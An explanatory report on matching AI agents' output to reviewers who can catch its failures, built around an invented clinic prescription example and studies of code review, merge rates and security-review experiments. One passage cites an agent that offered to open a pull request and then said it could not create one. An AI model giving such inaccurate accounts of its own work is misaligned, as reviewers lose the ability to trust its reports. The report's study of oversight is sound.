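# Matching AI agents' work to reviewers who can catch its failures

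## Agent outputs, reviewers and the failures they look for

An AI agent is a software system that takes an instruction and carries it out over many steps. Along the way it reads files, searches for information, writes and runs code, and fixes some of its own mistakes. Its output is whatever it delivers for review at the end: a change to a program, a report, a mathematical proof, a plan, or a record of actions it has already taken. A reviewer then decides whether anyone should rely on that output. The reviewer is often a person, sometimes another AI system, and has seldom watched the agent work.

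The errors a reviewer misses depend on what the reviewer knows. A programmer who spots a badly built function in seconds may miss a wrong drug dose that a pharmacist might catch, though the pharmacist might be unable to judge the function. An approval therefore means little unless you know who gave it and what errors that person could notice.

### What a reviewer does

Much of the evidence on review comes from software development, because programmers routinely check each other's work and leave a written record. A programmer or an agent edits a separate copy of a project's code and submits the changes as a pull request, a proposal to add them to the shared version. Automated tests run, one or more reviewers read the changed lines and comment, the author revises, and someone with authority over the project merges the changes or rejects them.

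Besides looking for errors, reviewers of AI-written pull requests work out what a change is for, weigh its risks, ask for clarification and judge whether the tests and other evidence are good enough, according to *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), a survey of 239 practitioners by Rahman, Alam and colleagues. Someone reviewing an agent's research report does much the same, for example by opening some of the cited sources and checking that the conclusion follows from them.

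Code review used to be more formal. Fagan's 1976 inspection procedure had assigned roles, a trained moderator and written checklists, according to Kamalı, Haratian and colleagues' *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026). Later studies cast doubt on the value of inspection meetings, and the code-hosting site GitHub, launched in 2008, made the pull request popular. Pull request review is quicker, but it often leaves reviewers to decide what to look for. In a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders by the publisher LeadDev, only 14% said their organisations had clear and consistently applied standards for reviewing AI-generated code, as Kerner reported in *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (2026). CodeRabbit, which sells an AI review tool, sponsored the survey.

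### Why passing the tests is not enough

A test is a program that runs the new code on a chosen input and compares the result with an expected answer. Most projects run their tests before anyone looks at the change. Kamalı and colleagues cite a study of GitHub projects from before AI agents, which found that over 90% had set up automatic checks like these. The checks save reviewers a lot of work by catching code that does not build and many simple mistakes.

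But a test checks only a case its author thought of, against the answer its author believed correct. This matters more when an agent writes both the code and the tests. If the agent misreads the requirement, both can contain the same mistake, and the tests pass. Rahman and colleagues describe pull requests that have plausible code, a polished description and generated tests, but still leave reviewers unsure about unusual cases, the fit with the rest of the project, and who will maintain the code. Their respondents wanted evidence beyond a passing test run before putting effort into such a change.

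Agents' code, like human code, needs review because tests cannot check a requirement that nobody wrote into them. This is true even if agents write code as well as people do. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026), a comparison of five coding agents on real projects, found that in popular projects, agent pull requests contained patterns suggestive of security weaknesses no more often than human ones did. The differences between agents were larger. Relative to a common baseline, the odds that a project later undid a merged change were about half as high for the best agent and about a third higher for the worst.

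### The clinic example

The example used throughout is invented. A clinic wants patients on long-term medicines to be able to request their next supply through its website, without an appointment. Its developer gives the job to an agent, which returns a pull request with a clear description and a full set of passing tests. A second web programmer, who is experienced and careful, reads the change and approves it, even though it contains four failures.

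The first failure concerns timing. When a request arrives, the code checks for an open order for the same medicine and creates one if there is none. If a patient with a slow connection presses the button twice, and both checks run before either order is created, the pharmacy receives two orders. Every line seems correct when read in sequence, and tests that send one request at a time will pass. To notice the problem, a reviewer needs to understand concurrency, meaning how programs behave when several operations overlap. A reviewer who does will be suspicious of any gap between a check and the action that depends on it.

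The second lets a patient open another patient's record. The address of each record ends in a number, and a patient who changes the number sees a stranger's prescriptions. The code checks that the visitor has logged in but not that the record belongs to them. To catch this, a reviewer needs to know about security and be in the habit of trying things an ordinary user would have no reason to try.

The dose conversion is also wrong. The medicine is a liquid with 250 milligrams in every 5 millilitres, but the code treats it as having 250 milligrams in each millilitre. A patient who should take 500 milligrams needs 10 millilitres, but the website tells them to take 2, a fifth of the proper dose. The agent's test also expects 2, so it passes. The web programmer sees a division that works, but a pharmacist, or a nurse who often gives this medicine, would probably find the figure odd without reading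 any code.

Last, the system keeps each request, with the patient's name and medicine, for ten years. Suppose privacy law in the clinic's country allows only two. The retention period is one number in a settings file and causes no malfunction, so only someone who knows the law and which category of record these requests fall into has a reason to object.

Each of these belongs to a different failure class, a group of errors that take the same knowledge to recognise, regardless of how serious they are or where in the code they occur. A specialist reviewer has training or experience in a particular class or subject. A generalist reviewer can review the whole output competently but has no special training in the class at issue. Both labels are relative, so a security engineer is a specialist on the exposed records and a generalist on the dose.

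Three more terms describe how well a review went. A reviewer's detection rate for a class of failure is the share of such failures in the reviewed outputs that the reviewer reports. A false alarm is a report of a failure that doesn't exist, such as a complaint about a missing permission check that another part of the system already performs. An escaped failure is one that passes review and is discovered later, for instance when a patient calls the clinic to complain. Counts of escaped failures usually understate how many failures reviewers missed, because some are never discovered.

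### Three reasons for a miss

The clinic's programmer missed all four failures, though not for one reason.

The programmer missed the dose error because they did not know how manufacturers state the strength of liquid medicines. Nothing on the screen looks wrong to a person without that knowledge, so reading more slowly or being told to take care over doses would not have helped much. The remedy is to have someone who has that knowledge review the dose.

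Suppose the programmer who missed the exposed records had fixed this flaw in other projects, but this time was reading to see whether the feature worked and the code was tidy. The programmer then knew enough to catch the flaw but was not looking for it, and the remedy is to add an instruction to check who can open each record. Kamalı and colleagues cite a finding that may reflect the same problem. Reviewers with AI assistance raised more minor issues but no more serious ones, and Kamalı and colleagues suggest that the assistance draws attention to the easier problems. The finding is also compatible with reviewers being unable to recognise the serious defects in the first place.

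A reviewer may also not see the information needed to identify a failure. Whether the double press produces two orders depends on the clinic's database, which might have a rule that refuses a second open order. Any such rule would be in a file the agent did not change, and a pull request shows mainly the changed lines. Even a programmer who understands concurrency and is looking for this problem may be unable to tell whether it exists. The reviewer needs more context, such as the database definition or a working copy of the site to test.

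Kamalı and colleagues call missing context reviewers' primary challenge, drawing on research that largely predates agents. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) examined how often reviewers point an author to existing code outside the submitted change. These comments became more common as projects grew, on both human and agent pull requests. A steeper rise might be expected for agents, since an agent may see less of a large project than a person who works in it, but the study found only weak evidence of this, and that evidence depended on how the analysis was set up.

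Agents may add a gap of their own, because the record of their instructions, steps and choices is often lost once the code is ready. This problem recurs in the industry documents analysed in *What Will Replace Pull Requests?* (2026). Companies selling tools raised it most, and some of their tools store this history, so their emphasis warrants some caution. Still, the history could matter in the clinic's case. If the developer had told the agent to keep requests for as long as medical records, that would explain the ten years, and a reviewer who saw the instruction could question it.

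After a failure has escaped review, showing the reviewer the faulty line with everything it depends on and asking what is wrong helps to identify why they missed it. A reviewer who still sees no problem lacked the knowledge. One who sees it at once either was not looking for it or did not have the material in view, and the record of the review will often show which. The reason matters because some remedies are easier to provide than others. Adding a sentence to the instructions takes almost no effort and extra context takes time to read, but a second reviewer with rare expertise may not be available this week. Sometimes the clinic will need more than one remedy, because a privacy lawyer who never sees the settings file will miss the ten years just as the programmer did.

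### How much there is to review

In September 2026, agents wrote the first draft of 110 million pull requests on GitHub, about six times as many as in March. Their share of all pull requests rose from 17% to more than 40% over the same period. Rojas (2026), in *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests*, takes these numbers from GitHub's annual report on its platform and notes that they include only agents GitHub can detect, so the true share is probably higher. Of the agent pull requests, 87% change several files, compared with 79% of the others. The volume of agents' reports, analyses and proofs is harder to establish because they reach readers by many routes, while a large number of pull requests pass through one site.

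Reviewers' time has not grown to match. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, followed 718 companies that adopted AI coding tools at different dates. After companies adopted agents, the number of pull requests rose by 23%, reviews took longer, and reviewers sent back a larger share of changes for revision. In a November update covering 655 companies, which Woodruff summarised in *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News* (2026), pull requests rose by 35.7% and the wait between submission and approval grew by 56.1%. Companies responded by putting an estimated 43.4% more labour into review. Bug reports per developer did not change significantly, which is encouraging, but they cover only the failures that somebody noticed.

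The pattern is stronger among individual developers. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (2026), Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that developers who began working alongside agents produced 741% more lines of code and 65% more pull requests, but only 20% more software releases. They attribute the shrinking gains to the stages that still depend on people, including review.

Adding reviewers without regard to what they know does not relieve the shortage, because the knowledge is unevenly spread. In the November data that Woodruff reports, someone already familiar with the code carried out 82.8% of reviews, so review capacity depends on how many people understand each part of a system. That familiarity helps with missing context, but it does not help a reviewer catch a wrong dose, and in most companies the equivalent of the pharmacist does not review code.

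Across the projects studied in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026), an average of 34.5% of agent pull requests merged with no human review, slightly more than the 30.5% of human ones. The difference was in who reviewed them. For agent pull requests, the only reviewer was most often the person who had set the agent to work. Whether that person counts as an independent check on the agent or as an author reviewing their own work with a new tool, the change has been checked using only one person's knowledge, and in the clinic's case that person is a web developer.

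*The End of Code Review* (Monperrus, 2026) concludes that human review is no longer necessary. It argues that agents can serve every purpose of code review at lower cost, and that requiring people to read everything agents write gives no meaningful assurance and cannot keep up with the volume. The figures on waiting times lend some support to the point about volume. But handing review to agents would not solve the clinic's problem, since an AI reviewer can also lack the pharmacist's knowledge, work from instructions that never mention doses, or receive only the changed lines.

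## What ordinary code reviewers catch and miss

The usual code reviewer is another programmer with no special expertise in areas such as concurrency, security or medicine. Researchers have studied for decades what such reviewers find in code written by people. Studies of code written by agents are mostly from 2025 and 2026, and they provide far better evidence on how much people review than on what reviewers miss.

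### What reviewers find in human code

Researchers usually divide review findings into two groups. A functional defect makes the program do the wrong thing, as all four failures in the clinic's code do. A maintainability defect, which some papers call an evolvability defect, makes the code harder to understand or change without affecting the program's behaviour. Examples include a misleading name and the same calculation written out in two places.

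Reviewers mostly find maintainability defects. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* attributes this finding to Mäntylä and Lassenius (2009), who studied industrial and student reviews, and to Beller and colleagues (2014), who studied two open-source projects. *A Systematic Literature Review and Taxonomy of Modern Code Review* (2021) gives a ratio of 75 maintainability changes to 25 functional ones. Code authors made 10% to 22% of these changes without a reviewer's comment prompting them.

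Bacchelli and Bird found in 2013 that reviews at Microsoft spread knowledge of the code, kept the team aware of changes and produced alternative solutions. In *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review*, Zhong, Noei and colleagues (2026) used a language model to sort 278,790 review conversations from 300 open-source projects into Bacchelli and Bird's categories. When people reviewed human-written code, about half of their opening comments suggested improvements to clarity, style or structure and 31% asked for an explanation, which leaves at most a fifth for everything else, including defects.

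The classification studies count only the defects that reviewers reported, so they don't show that reviewers are bad at finding functional defects. Authors usually try out their code before review, so there may be fewer functional defects left to find. Suppose a batch of changes contains 300 maintainability defects and 30 functional ones, and reviewers report 75 maintainability defects and 25 functional ones. They have caught a quarter of the maintainability defects and five-sixths of the functional ones. If the batch had contained 250 functional defects, the same report would mean they caught only a tenth of them.

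Results from Fagan's formal inspections come closer to measuring a detection rate. Kamalı and colleagues write that these inspections sometimes found up to 80% of errors before testing. But that share leaves out errors nobody discovered, and a trained team with a checklist puts in much more effort than one programmer reading a pull request.

### What a maintainer knows

A maintainer is responsible for a project and decides which changes go in. An equally skilled stranger can judge the changed lines, but a maintainer also knows the code around them. In one case from *Reviewing Beyond the Change*, an agent edited a project's documentation, and a reviewer remarked that users more commonly needed a different version of the function being documented. That version already existed in a file the agent had not touched, so someone reading only the changed lines could not have known about it.

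In that study, 6.5% of 92,042 comments on agents' pull requests named existing code outside the change. The true share is probably higher, because the automatic method missed many such references. Reviewers point to a function the author could have reused, a module whose conventions the change should follow, or a file that limits where new code can go. Many of these conventions are unwritten, and people learn them by working in the project.

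This kind of knowledge can sometimes make up for a lack of specialist training. Suppose every other page on the clinic's website calls a shared function to confirm that a record belongs to the visitor. A maintainer might notice that the new page doesn't call it, and so catch the exposed records without thinking about attackers, while a reviewer who didn't know the code would see a working page with a login check.

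Research on human code suggests that reviewers do better when they know the code, although the evidence is indirect. The 2021 literature review cites two studies in which reviewers who knew the code gave more useful feedback. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* cites a 2016 study by Thongtanunam and colleagues, which found a strong relationship between the share of a module's reviewers who lacked expertise in it and its defects after release. Difficult modules may explain some of that relationship, since they could have both fewer experts and more defects. Code authors also seem to value project knowledge. In Zhong and colleagues' data, they adopted 75.8% of the code suggestions that shared such knowledge, compared with 56.5% of all human suggestions.

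### What maintainers reject after the tests pass

METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, has run two studies comparing automated tests with human judgement of agents' code. In one, *Research Update* (2025), an agent using Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. Its code passed the tests written by the projects' developers in 38% of attempts. METR's staff, who were not maintainers of these projects, examined 15 of its pull requests and judged that none could be merged without changes.

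Only four of those 15 pull requests had passed the tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, three had formatting or similar problems, and two had other weaknesses in code quality. In one, the core function was wrong. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to repair each of the four. Four pull requests are too few to give reliable rates, but all four had problems that the tests missed.

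In the larger study, by METR (2026), four maintainers of the Python projects scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest reviewed 296 AI-written changes without being told whether a human or an AI had written each one. The tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark that uses tests to score solutions to 500 real problems from open-source projects. Most of the changes had passed those tests, but the maintainers would not have merged roughly half of the ones that passed.

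That estimate already allows for disagreement among maintainers. METR mixed in 47 human-written changes that the projects had merged years before, and the maintainers accepted only 68% of them. METR treated 68% as the ceiling, so a model whose changes were accepted 34% of the time would score 50%. The maintainers who rejected previously merged changes may have noticed something the original reviewers missed, or they may have had different standards. METR leans towards the second explanation because the maintainers rated the human changes as 90% of the way to being mergeable on average.

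The maintainers gave a main reason for each rejection. Some changes were wordy or ignored the project's standards, some broke other code, and some did not solve the original problem or had bugs. The last two reasons are direct evidence that maintainers catch functional defects that tests miss. Complaints about code quality are evidence that tests rarely encode a project's standards.

The study is a limited guide to current agents. Its newest model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, is now outdated. Each model had one attempt and no chance to respond to feedback, so METR does not claim that the agents were incapable of mergeable work. The tasks were also small, with human solutions averaging about 17 changed lines. Nobody had a full list of the defects in each change, so the study cannot show how many the maintainers overlooked.

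FrontierCode, a newer benchmark, tries to capture what maintainers look for. Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode* reports that more than 20 open-source developers built its tasks from projects they maintain, spending over 40 hours on each. Cognition sells a coding agent, so it has an interest in how such agents are judged. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* explains that the current version scores 150 tasks using hidden tests and a maintainer's criteria for behaviour, damage to existing features, style and project conventions. Written criteria could also help a reviewer unfamiliar with the project, but like tests, they include only what their author thought of.

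### How often people review agents' pull requests

Published estimates of the share of agents' pull requests that no person reviews range from about 14% to over 90%, partly because researchers count different things. *A Task-Level Evaluation of AI Agents in Open-Source Projects* (2026) looked for written review comments from people or bots. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) looked for any visible human involvement in the review, in projects with at least 100 GitHub stars, a measure of popularity. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* counted only merged pull requests. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) counted formal reviews by someone other than the author, in the public projects of AI developers and other organisations with notable AI work.

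| Study | What counts as unreviewed | Agents' or AI-assisted pull requests | Other pull requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| *A Task-Level Evaluation of AI Agents in Open-Source Projects* | No written review comment | 90.6% | – |
| Duma and colleagues, all projects | No visible human part | 84% | – |
| Duma and colleagues, projects with both kinds | No visible human part | 69.9% | 69.2% |
| *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* | Merged with no human review | Over 50% in mid-2025, falling towards 14% by early 2026 | About 14% |
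| *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* | No formal review by another person | About 28% | About 20% |

The highest figures overstate neglect because Duma and colleagues had to class a change as unreviewed if a maintainer merged it without commenting, even if the maintainer had read every line. Their comparison within the same projects is more informative. It showed that people visibly took part in reviewing agent and human work about equally often, so much of the apparent neglect of agents' code seems to come from the projects where agents are active. In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, weighting the figures by contributor also eliminates the gap, which suggests that a few prolific AI users account for much of it.

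Studies disagree on whether reviews of agents' work have become more careful over time. The fall towards 14% in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* suggests that projects grew more careful after an early period of merging agents' work unchecked. (The study's average for human pull requests, the 30.5% given earlier, may be higher because it gives small projects as much weight as busy ones.) But the study also cites research by Yu and colleagues, who followed individual reviewers and found that they approved more and commented less as they saw more agent work. Both findings could be true if more pull requests now get a reviewer but each reviewer looks less closely.

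### What reviewers write about agents' code

The survey by Rahman and colleagues cites a finding that people go through 11.8% more review rounds with AI-generated code than with human code. The figure comes from Zhong and colleagues, who counted comments in conversations about particular blocks of changed lines, not rounds of revising the whole pull request. The average rose from 1.76 comments per conversation to about 1.97, or roughly one extra comment in every five conversations. Some of the extra comments were agents' replies to the reviewer. In one 16-turn exchange, an agent offered to open a separate pull request and, when the reviewer asked where it was, replied that it could not create one.

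In *Understanding Dominant Themes in Reviewing Agentic AI-authored Code*, which Rahman and colleagues cite, Haider and Zimmermann (2026) used a language model to sort about 19,000 comments on agents' pull requests into twelve themes. Functionality and logic made up 38.5% of the comments, followed by restructuring (14%), documentation (11.4%), style (10.3%) and requests to undo something (10%). Only 2.9% concerned security.

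The gap between the 38.5% and the 25% functional share in human code doesn't show that agents make more functional errors, because the 38.5% theme also includes suggestions about new features and ways of implementing them. The study also doesn't describe removing comments by AI reviewers, which wrote 72% of the review comments Duma and colleagues counted in the same collection of pull requests. Filtering can remove most of the comments. *Are We All Using Agents the Same Way?* (2026) started with 9,403 comments on accepted agent pull requests and had 2,735 left after removing bot comments, simple acknowledgements, comments not in English and the like.

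Zhong and colleagues separated human reviewers from AI reviewers and found that people ask fewer questions about agents' code than about other people's. Requests for explanation made up 31% of opening comments on people's code but 17% on agents' code. Comments that proposed a change without asking a question or identifying a weakness rose from 11.7% to 32.6%. Duma and colleagues found a similar difference, with instructions to an AI tool making up 26% of human comments on agents' pull requests and 1.6% on people's. An instruction to fix a failing test counts as human participation, but it is poor evidence that anyone checked the code for errors such as a wrong dose.

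### How reviewers choose what to read

Reviewers who cannot read every pull request have to choose which to review. Respondents to Rahman and colleagues' survey wanted a limited change, a reason that made sense for the project, a contributor who answered questions, and someone to maintain the code after it was merged. Without these, they might postpone the request, pass it to someone else, review it more strictly or reject it. They did not describe AI authorship in itself as a reason for rejection. With newcomers, they cared more about how the person took part in the current review than about their reputation.

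Rahman and colleagues cite a study by Hora and Robbes that found AI policies in 118 of the 1,000 most-starred projects on GitHub. Of those policies, 78% allowed AI-assisted contributions and 74% required human involvement.

These are sensible ways to protect reviewers' time, but they select for pull requests that are easy to review. The clinic's pull request would do well even though the dose is wrong, because it has a clear description, passing tests and a developer on hand to answer questions.

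### Whether AI-written code fails differently

Reviewers learned their habits on human code, so they may look in the wrong places if AI-written code fails differently. *Human-Written vs. AI-Generated Code* (Cotroneo, Improta and Liguori, 2025) compared functions from more than 17,000 GitHub projects with functions that ChatGPT, DeepSeek-Coder and Qwen-Coder wrote from descriptions of what the code should do. The comparison covered over 500,000 samples in Python and Java.

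The AI-written code was simpler and more repetitive. It more often contained unused elements, leftover debugging code and mistakes in assigning values to variables. The human code had more complicated logic and more faults in handling errors. The AI models also produced more code with security weaknesses. For other defects, the AI code had about 4,000 fewer defective samples than the human code in Python but 22,000 more in Java.

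These findings are a weak guide to what reviewers should expect from agents today. All three models are outdated, and they wrote isolated functions without running them, whereas an agent can run its code and fix many such mistakes before anyone sees them. Automated tools also counted all the defects by searching for known patterns. One of the 350 rules for Python defects concerned timing, as did 11 of the 226 for Java. Those rules could easily miss the clinic's duplicate orders, and no general rule about code could reveal that a medicine's strength was wrong.

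The mix of failures also changes from one model to the next. In METR's 2026 study, maintainers accepted only a slightly larger share of changes from Claude 4 Opus than from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but many failures shifted from failing the tests to poor code quality alone. OpenAI's GPT-5 was much weaker on code quality than the Claude models. If a team trains its reviewers on one agent's typical mistakes, that training may be out of date when the team changes models.

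### Why merge rates do not measure detection

Many studies of agents' pull requests report how many were merged, because GitHub records merges automatically. That number is a poor substitute for the share of failures that reviewers catch, because projects leave pull requests unmerged for reasons unrelated to any failure a reviewer found. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* cites a study by Ehsani and colleagues in which most rejections came from reviewers abandoning the request, duplicates, and failing builds or tests. It also cites research by Hindi and colleagues in which most rejected pull requests were closed without any comment on the code.

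A pull request can also be merged after a reviewer catches a mistake in it. If a reviewer notices the clinic's wrong dose and the developer corrects it, the pull request is merged and counts the same as one that nobody read.

Even when every rejection is a judgement about the code, reviewers with the same merge rate can differ widely in how many failures they catch. Suppose two reviewers each receive the same 100 pull requests, 20 of which contain a serious failure, and each rejects 20. One rejects exactly the faulty ones. The other rejects pull requests over style issues unrelated to the failures, and so catches about four of the faulty ones by chance. Both have a merge rate of 80%, so telling them apart requires knowing which pull requests were faulty.

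## What security reviewers catch, and what asking for a security review changes

Some researchers have identified changes that contained a security flaw by tracing flaws found later back to the reviews they had passed. Others have planted flaws in code and asked people to review it. Nearly all of this research concerns code that people wrote.

### Which security flaws get past reviewers

*Why Security Defects Go Unnoticed during Code Reviews?* (Paul, Turzo and Bosu, 2021) studies code reviews from Chromium OS, the open-source project behind the operating system of Google's Chromebook laptops. It compares 516 reviews in which someone caught a security defect with 374 in which reviewers approved a change that contained one. It sorts the defects using the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public catalogue of types of software security weakness. These are some of the larger classes.

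| Type of weakness | CWE number | Caught in review | Escaped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use of a dangerous function | 676 | 53 | 0 |
| Failure to release a resource | 404 | 71 | 4 |
| Race condition | 362 | 73 | 10 |
| Incorrect calculation | 682 | 65 | 17 |
| Access control | 284 | 8 | 58 |
| Input validation | 20 | 9 | 72 |
| Use of a resource after its release | 672 | 3 | 62 |

The dangerous functions are easy to spot because a reviewer who knows them can recognize their names. One of them, strcpy, copies text without checking that it fits, so text that is too long overwrites adjacent memory. An access control defect, like the clinic's exposed records, takes more work to find because the reviewer has to learn who can reach the code and what checks the rest of the program has already made. Using a resource after its release can also involve distant parts of a program, if one part releases memory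 that another keeps using.

Paul and colleagues conclude that reviewers tend to catch defects they can recognise from a few lines and miss those that require a wider view of the program or a test run. They reached this explanation by examining the classes after they had the counts, and it has exceptions. The clinic's duplicate orders come from a race condition, a fault that depends on how operations overlap, yet reviewers caught most of the race conditions in the sample. Paul and colleagues infer that Chromium OS developers know this kind of programming well. A faulty conversion between data types can sit in a single line, but reviewers caught only one of these and missed 16. Reviewers' knowledge may therefore matter as much as the amount of code they have to look at.

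The counts are useful for comparing classes, but they are not detection rates, because the two groups of reviews were collected in different ways. Paul and colleagues found the caught defects by searching the comments on about 405,000 reviews for 105 security-related words and checking the matches by hand. They found the escaped defects by tracing 239 security bugs that the project had later fixed back to the changes that introduced them. If the project had found and fixed twice as many bugs, the last column might have doubled even though the reviewers had done nothing differently.

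Even the comparison between classes needs caution. The search words included "strcpy", "race" and "deadlock" but not "validate" or "sanitise", so the search probably picked up some kinds of comment better than others. One bug could also count several times if several changes had contributed to it. An overlooked dangerous function joins the escaped group only if somebody later discovers that it causes a security problem, so the zero in the table doesn't mean that reviewers spot every one.

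Still, the difference between race conditions (73 against 10) and access control (8 against 58) is very wide. The search words included "permission", "privilege" and "authenticate", so a poor choice of words is unlikely to explain all of it.

### Knowing the file and having reviewed a lot

Paul and colleagues also found that reviewers were more likely to catch the defect when they had taken part in a larger share of the file's earlier reviews, which fits the evidence that maintainers benefit from knowing the surrounding code. Reviewers were less likely to catch it when the change touched many directories, and this was the strongest predictor in the analysis. The number of reviewers made no significant difference.

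Reviewers who had done more reviews were more likely to miss the defect. Paul and colleagues suggest that busy reviewers may be tired or hurried, or that ordinary reviewing doesn't build the skills needed to spot security problems. Timing may also explain the result. A reviewer's total only grows, so if more of the escaped defects came from later years, their reviewers would have higher totals for that reason alone. The result is weak evidence that experience makes reviewers worse, but it gives a team little reason to rely on its most prolific reviewer for security.

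Reviewers were also more likely to catch a security defect when the change was labelled as a bug fix. That may be because they expect more problems in code that has already had a bug. If so, reviewers are able to catch some of the defects they now miss, and changing what they look for should help.

### What a security instruction changes

*Less is More* (Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues, 2022) tested this in an online experiment with 150 participants, most of them working software engineers. Each reviewed the same 160 lines of website registration code, written for the experiment. The code contained two security flaws. When a database error occurred, it copied the new user's private details into a log file. It also protected passwords with MD5, a method of scrambling data long known to be too weak for this purpose.

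The experiment randomly assigned participants to four groups. One group received no special instructions. Another received a definition of a software vulnerability and a request to look for security issues. The other two received the same request and a checklist, with 22 general items for one group and seven items chosen to suit this code for the other.

| Instructions | Developers | Found the log leak | Found the weak password protection |
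|---|---|---|---|
| None about security | 33 | 1 (3%) | 7 (21%) |
| Look for security issues | 41 | 19 (46%) | 25 (61%) |
| The same, with a general checklist | 35 | 16 (46%) | 20 (57%) |
| The same, with a tailored checklist | 41 | 19 (46%) | 28 (68%) |

(The paper prints the last percentage as 61%, but 28 of 41 is 68%.)

Braz and colleagues report that developers with security instructions were eight times more likely to detect a vulnerability. That figure is an odds ratio, not a ratio of probabilities. Of the 117 developers in the three instructed groups, 84 found at least one of the two flaws and 33 found neither, which gives odds of about 2.5. In the uninstructed group, 8 found at least one and 25 found neither, which gives odds of 0.32. Dividing 2.5 by 0.32 gives about eight.

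Instructed developers had a 72% probability of finding something, compared with 24% for uninstructed developers, so they were three times as likely to do so. An eightfold increase from 24% would be impossible because it would exceed 100%. Odds ratios are close to probability ratios when success is rare in both groups, but the two differ more as success becomes common.

A threefold improvement is still large for a short instruction, and because the instruction was assigned at random, differences between the developers are unlikely to explain it. This means many of the uninstructed developers knew enough to find a flaw but weren't looking for one. Their own accounts partly support this. Those who missed the log leak most often said they had focused on other things, such as the structure of the code. One who missed the weak password protection had assumed someone else would assess security separately.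 The only uninstructed developer to notice the log leak worked at a bank that sends its staff warnings about this mistake.

The instruction did not give reviewers knowledge they lacked. Just over half of the developers who received only the instruction missed the log leak, and 39% missed the weak password protection. Lack of knowledge was the usual explanation for missing the password flaw, and it may also be why the checklists added so little. An item about weak algorithms doesn't help someone who believes that MD5 is a sound choice, as one participant with a checklist did.

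Everyone given a checklist had also been told to look for security issues, so the experiment doesn't show how a checklist affects reviewers who haven't been told to. With around 40 people in each group, the experiment could also have missed a real benefit of ten percentage points.

The experiment also does not show whether the instruction has drawbacks. Braz and colleagues removed every other problem they could find from the code, so they could not tell whether people looking for security flaws began to overlook ordinary bugs. They do not report the number of false alarms. The participants were volunteers reading a short piece of unfamiliar code, and they faced no consequences if they missed something.

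### What reviewers miss even after a warning

An experiment from the previous year suggests that how much a prompt helps depends heavily on the flaw. In *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?*, Braz, Fregnan and colleagues asked 146 participants, again mostly developers, to review code for managing employees' holidays. The code had two versions, and both used something a user had typed without properly checking it.

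In one version, the program built a database command by inserting whatever the user had entered as an employee number. An attacker could enter part of a command instead, and the database would run it. This flaw, called SQL injection, is a standard textbook example. The other version let employees buy extra days of holiday without checking that the number of days was positive, so an employee who asked for minus five days would receive money instead of paying it.

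On a first reading, 52 of 80 developers (65%) found the injection, but only 14 of 66 (21%, although the paper's text gives 18%) found the missing check on the number of days. The paper describes the injection as seven times more likely to be found, but this is again an odds ratio. The ratio of the two percentages is about three. Both flaws have the same cause and a similar remedy. The main difference is that many developers have seen this kind of injection before and recognise it.

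Braz and colleagues then told the participants that the code contained a vulnerability, without saying what kind, and let those who had missed it look again. Another 20 found it (13 the injection and 7 the missing check), and the other 60 missed it again. By the end, 81% of the developers given code with the injection had found it, compared with 32% of those given code with the missing check, the less familiar flaw.

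The experiment had no group that simply read the code again, so some of the 20 might have succeeded on a second reading without any warning. The 2022 experiment avoids this problem because each person reviewed the code once. The lack of a comparison group matters less for the other 60, who failed even though they knew that a vulnerability existed and had fewer than 150 lines to search. Several of those who never found the missing check mistook an ordinary bug, which Braz and colleagues had also planted, for the vulnerability.

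Real reviews seldom come with such a warning, and reviewers seldom raise security themselves. Braz and colleagues cite a study by di Biase and colleagues in which only about 1% of review comments on the Chromium project concerned possible security flaws. Haider and Zimmermann found a higher share, 2.9%, for agents' pull requests, but neither figure accounts for how many flaws there were to comment on.

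For the clinic, these results suggest that asking the web programmer to check security would give them a reasonable chance of noticing the exposed records, because changing a number in a web address is a well-known trick. The request would help less with a weakness specific to the clinic's own rules. For example, if a patient could order a negative quantity of one medicine to cancel out a limit on another, the programmer would have to think of that attack themselves.

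Reviewers also miss flaws when they know security is their only task. Braz and colleagues cite an experiment by Edmundson and colleagues (2013), who hired 30 developers to review the security of a small web application. The application had seven known vulnerabilities of three common types, including SQL injection, and no developer found them all. More experienced developers were not necessarily more accurate, which is consistent with the Chromium OS result.

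Edmundson and colleagues also found that developers who reported more real vulnerabilities tended to report more false ones. Some of the apparent difference in skill between reviewers may therefore come from how sure they need to be before reporting a problem. A team that rewards reviewers only for the vulnerabilities they catch could end up with many false alarms to investigate.

### What a trained specialist adds

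None of these experiments shows how much better a trained security specialist would have done. The 2021 participants included one penetration tester, who attacks systems with the owner's permission, and one bug bounty hunter, who reports flaws to companies for a reward. Two people are too few to compare with the rest.

While preparing the 2022 experiment, Braz and colleagues asked two security engineers, one with five years of professional security experience and one with two, to try the task and to read the code before looking at the checklist. Both found both flaws. The published counts imply that 43 of the 117 instructed developers (37%) also found both, so the chance that two of them picked at random would both have done so is about 13%. The engineers' success is a small clue that training helps, but two people are too few to show how much.

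A fair comparison would give specialists and developers the same code and the same instruction. If the developers received no instruction, readers could mistake the effect of the instruction for the effect of the specialists' training. For example, developers found the log leak 3% of the time without the instruction and 46% of the time with it. If instructed specialists found it 60% of the time, they would be 57 percentage points ahead of the uninstructed developers, but only 14 of those points could be attributed to their being specialists.

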